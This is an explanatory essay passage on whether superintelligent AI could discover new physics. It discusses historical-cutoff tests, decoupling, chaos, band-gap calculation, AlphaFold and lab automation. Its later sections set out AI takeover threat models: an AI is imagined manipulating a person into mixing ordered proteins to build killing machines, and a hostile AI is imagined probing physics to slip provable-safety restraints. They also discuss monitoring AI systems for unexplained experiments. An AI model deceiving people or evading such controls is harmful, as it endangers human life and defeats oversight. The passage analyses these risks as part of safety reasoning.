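Testing any of this fairly is difficult. *The Einstein Test*, an opinion article, describes a procedure in which developers hand over their system's design and training methods before a committee picks a historical breakthrough. The system then gets everything known up to that point and nothing later. Telling a modern model to ignore later discoveries is not enough. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to identify which of two scientific proposals reinterpreted the existing facts.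 It was right 87 per cent of the time when it could see the original names, but did no better than chance when the researchers replaced them. The exception was relativity, which it got right every time, because the formula 1/√(1 − v²) identifies the theory whatever the symbols are called.

The alternative is to train a model from scratch on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this and checks for leaks by asking the model about 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that the training text included later writing. Berecki's Croatian news item *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* reports that the Machina Mirabilis project limited an AI to the knowledge of the early twentieth century, and that the AI failed to rediscover relativity or quantum physics. This failure is weak evidence about stronger systems, since there is far less old text than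 modern text to learn from.

### What deeper physics would be worth

Carroll argues that even if a superintelligence discovered the laws underlying the Core Theory, they would be of little practical use. He says the last newly discovered particle or force to be used in technology was arguably the pion, discovered in 1947. Since then, engineers have found cleverer ways to manipulate known particles and forces, and even quantum computers use laws that are more than half a century old. The particles still to be discovered either need an accelerator costing billions to produce and decay almost at once, or interact with matter too weakly to manipulate.

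If everyday matter doesn't depend on the deeper laws, webcam footage can't reveal them, and knowing them gives no new way to affect everyday matter. titotal also thinks an AI would probably need more experiments to find a final theory but would not need one to take over the world.

Some processes that the known forces forbid could be exceptions. Many unified theories predict magnetic monopoles, extremely heavy particles with a single magnetic pole. In the early 1980s, Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan calculated that some of these would make protons decay on contact, releasing over a hundred times as much energy per kilogram as fusing hydrogen. But nobody has found a monopole, and one at the usual predicted mass would be far too heavy for any accelerator to make.

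Decoupling is also useful to people who want to restrain an AI. A LessWrong commenter who favours systems with provable safety guarantees expects a hostile AI to search for flaws in our model of the universe. The commenter thinks the Core Theory is good enough to calculate how much time and energy the AI would need to reach conditions the theory doesn't cover. Another commenter objects that nobody can calculate what the Standard Model predicts for turbulence or most manufacturing processes, so a conflict with the theory could go unnoticed. That is true, but physicists have tested the forces between electrons and nuclei directly, in systems simple enough to calculate. Unpleasant surprises are more likely to come from known laws combining in ways nobody has thought through than from new physics.

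### Known laws, unknown consequences

Knowing the Core Theory doesn't tell anyone how a particular material, cell or society will behave. Carroll says it would be "ludicrous" to claim that we understand the theory of higher levels, and that knowing about atoms doesn't help much with psychology or economics.

titotal's example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a crystal cannot have. It sets the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb. In principle, one can calculate it by solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for all the electrons together. But a grid with ten points in each direction has 1,000 points, and the equation needs a value for every possible arrangement of the electrons on it. For the 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, that makes 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴ values, more than the number of atoms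 in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore approximate. One cheap method, LDA, treats the electrons at each point as if they were part of a uniform cloud. A better one, GW, accounts more carefully for how they affect each other. titotal assumes that LDA takes one minute for 100 outer electrons on a 128-core supercomputer, and works out how the times grow:

| Outer electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
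| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

LDA often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. In the comparison titotal cites, the best version of GW is still off by 7 per cent for calcium oxide and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. An error of 8 per cent in a gap of 2 eV would turn an orange-red LED yellow. titotal concludes that no current method can guarantee 1 per cent accuracy for an arbitrary material. The comparison dates from 2006, and newer methods may do better, but a superintelligence would also have to use approximations.

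Like the constants of an effective theory, a band gap is often much easier to measure than to calculate. A student can find the band gap of a piece of silicon by seeing which wavelengths of light it absorbs. This measurement includes the effects of impurities and temperature, which a calculation for ideal silicon leaves out. Calculation is most valuable for materials that nobody has made yet, where even a rough calculation can rule out most of a long list of candidates.

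Chaos is a different obstacle, and more computing power does little to remove it. Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so reducing the initial error lengthens the forecast only logarithmically. Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about ten days, weather simulations are less accurate than a guess from historical averages.

If billiard balls travel a metre between collisions, an error in position grows about 17-fold with each collision. Measuring the first ball a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only two or three collisions. Quantum mechanics limits the precision of any prediction of a ball's position one second ahead to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres. An error of that size is far smaller than a proton, but it grows larger than the ball after about 13 collisions. Chaos thus amplifies small-scale details into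 visible noise, even though decoupling hides the details themselves from large-scale observation.

Heninger and Johnson note that one can still often forecast the statistics of a chaotic system, just as climatologists can say July will be warmer than January, though in some systems the statistics also drift unpredictably. They report that single neurons can behave chaotically and think it likely that some important human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. Whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic is unknown. The effect on manipulation may also be modest, because a manipulator can watch how someone reacts and adjust, as a driver corrects for gusts of wind without forecasting them.

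Even without chaos, there may be no shortcut to predicting what a system will do. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that for some systems, the only way to find out what the rules lead to is to apply them step by step, which he calls computational irreducibility.

### Data that people already have

The best reply is that scientists may have collected far more evidence than they have understood. Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It did this by learning from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century, rather than by solving the Schrödinger equation. One LessWrong commenter concludes that the existing data had been enough to determine a better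 method, which people had failed to find, and that the same may be true of other sciences.

Medicine has a smaller example. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some researchers had found that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others had linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers turn white with cold. The two groups did not cite each other. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later found that it helped some patients.

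In both cases, though, the data came from the level being studied rather than from fundamental physics. AlphaFold needed measured protein structures, and Swanson's idea needed a trial. titotal adds that biologists use AlphaFold mostly alongside experiments, and that predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing a working machine out of proteins.

Fundamental physics may lack the evidence needed for progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2024 that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He was not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner. Hassabis puts more weight on the difficulty of the questions. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), a published conversation, he says there has been little progress in fifty years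 on questions such as what time and gravity are, "in part because they're so complex", and that AI could help.

A November 2026 preprint illustrates the disagreement. The physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked extensively with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a theory of quantum gravity in empty space. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the theory is said to give finite answers where other theories give infinities, to reproduce the formula for the entropy of black holes, and to recover Einstein's equations at low energies. Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt".

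Even if the mathematics is right, recovering Einstein's equations is a weak test, because any acceptable theory of quantum gravity must do so. String theory and loop quantum gravity, the best-known rival approaches, also reproduce the entropy formula, at least in some cases. *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a Science 2.0 article by a physicist, argues that AI could add another candidate, perhaps a better one, but that choosing between candidates requires data nobody has collected yet. Mathematical results can be checked without such data. IO+ also reports that Google DeepMind's systems solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős, with software checking the proofs.

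### Running new experiments

An AI that lacks data can try to collect them, and titotal thinks this matters a great deal for safety. In 2022 Yudkowsky described a takeover in which an AI orders custom proteins by email and persuades someone to mix them. The proteins form a tiny factory, which leads to machines that kill everyone at once. titotal guesses that several of these steps are too complicated to get right in the first few tries by calculation alone, and puts the chance that this is true of at least one step at over 99 per cent.

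titotal says that figure is a guess, and it applies only to this plan. titotal does not conclude that takeover is impossible, and suggests studying more practical methods in the same way. But if an AI has to experiment, its plans take months or years instead of days, leave room for mistakes and give people a chance to notice. titotal therefore proposes monitoring AI systems for unexplained experiments.

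Monitoring would be harder if AI systems ran experiments routinely. According to The News International, Anthropic's Claude controls laser pulses that hit a rubidium atom in Logan Wright's laboratory at Yale and collects the results, completing about a week of human work in a night.
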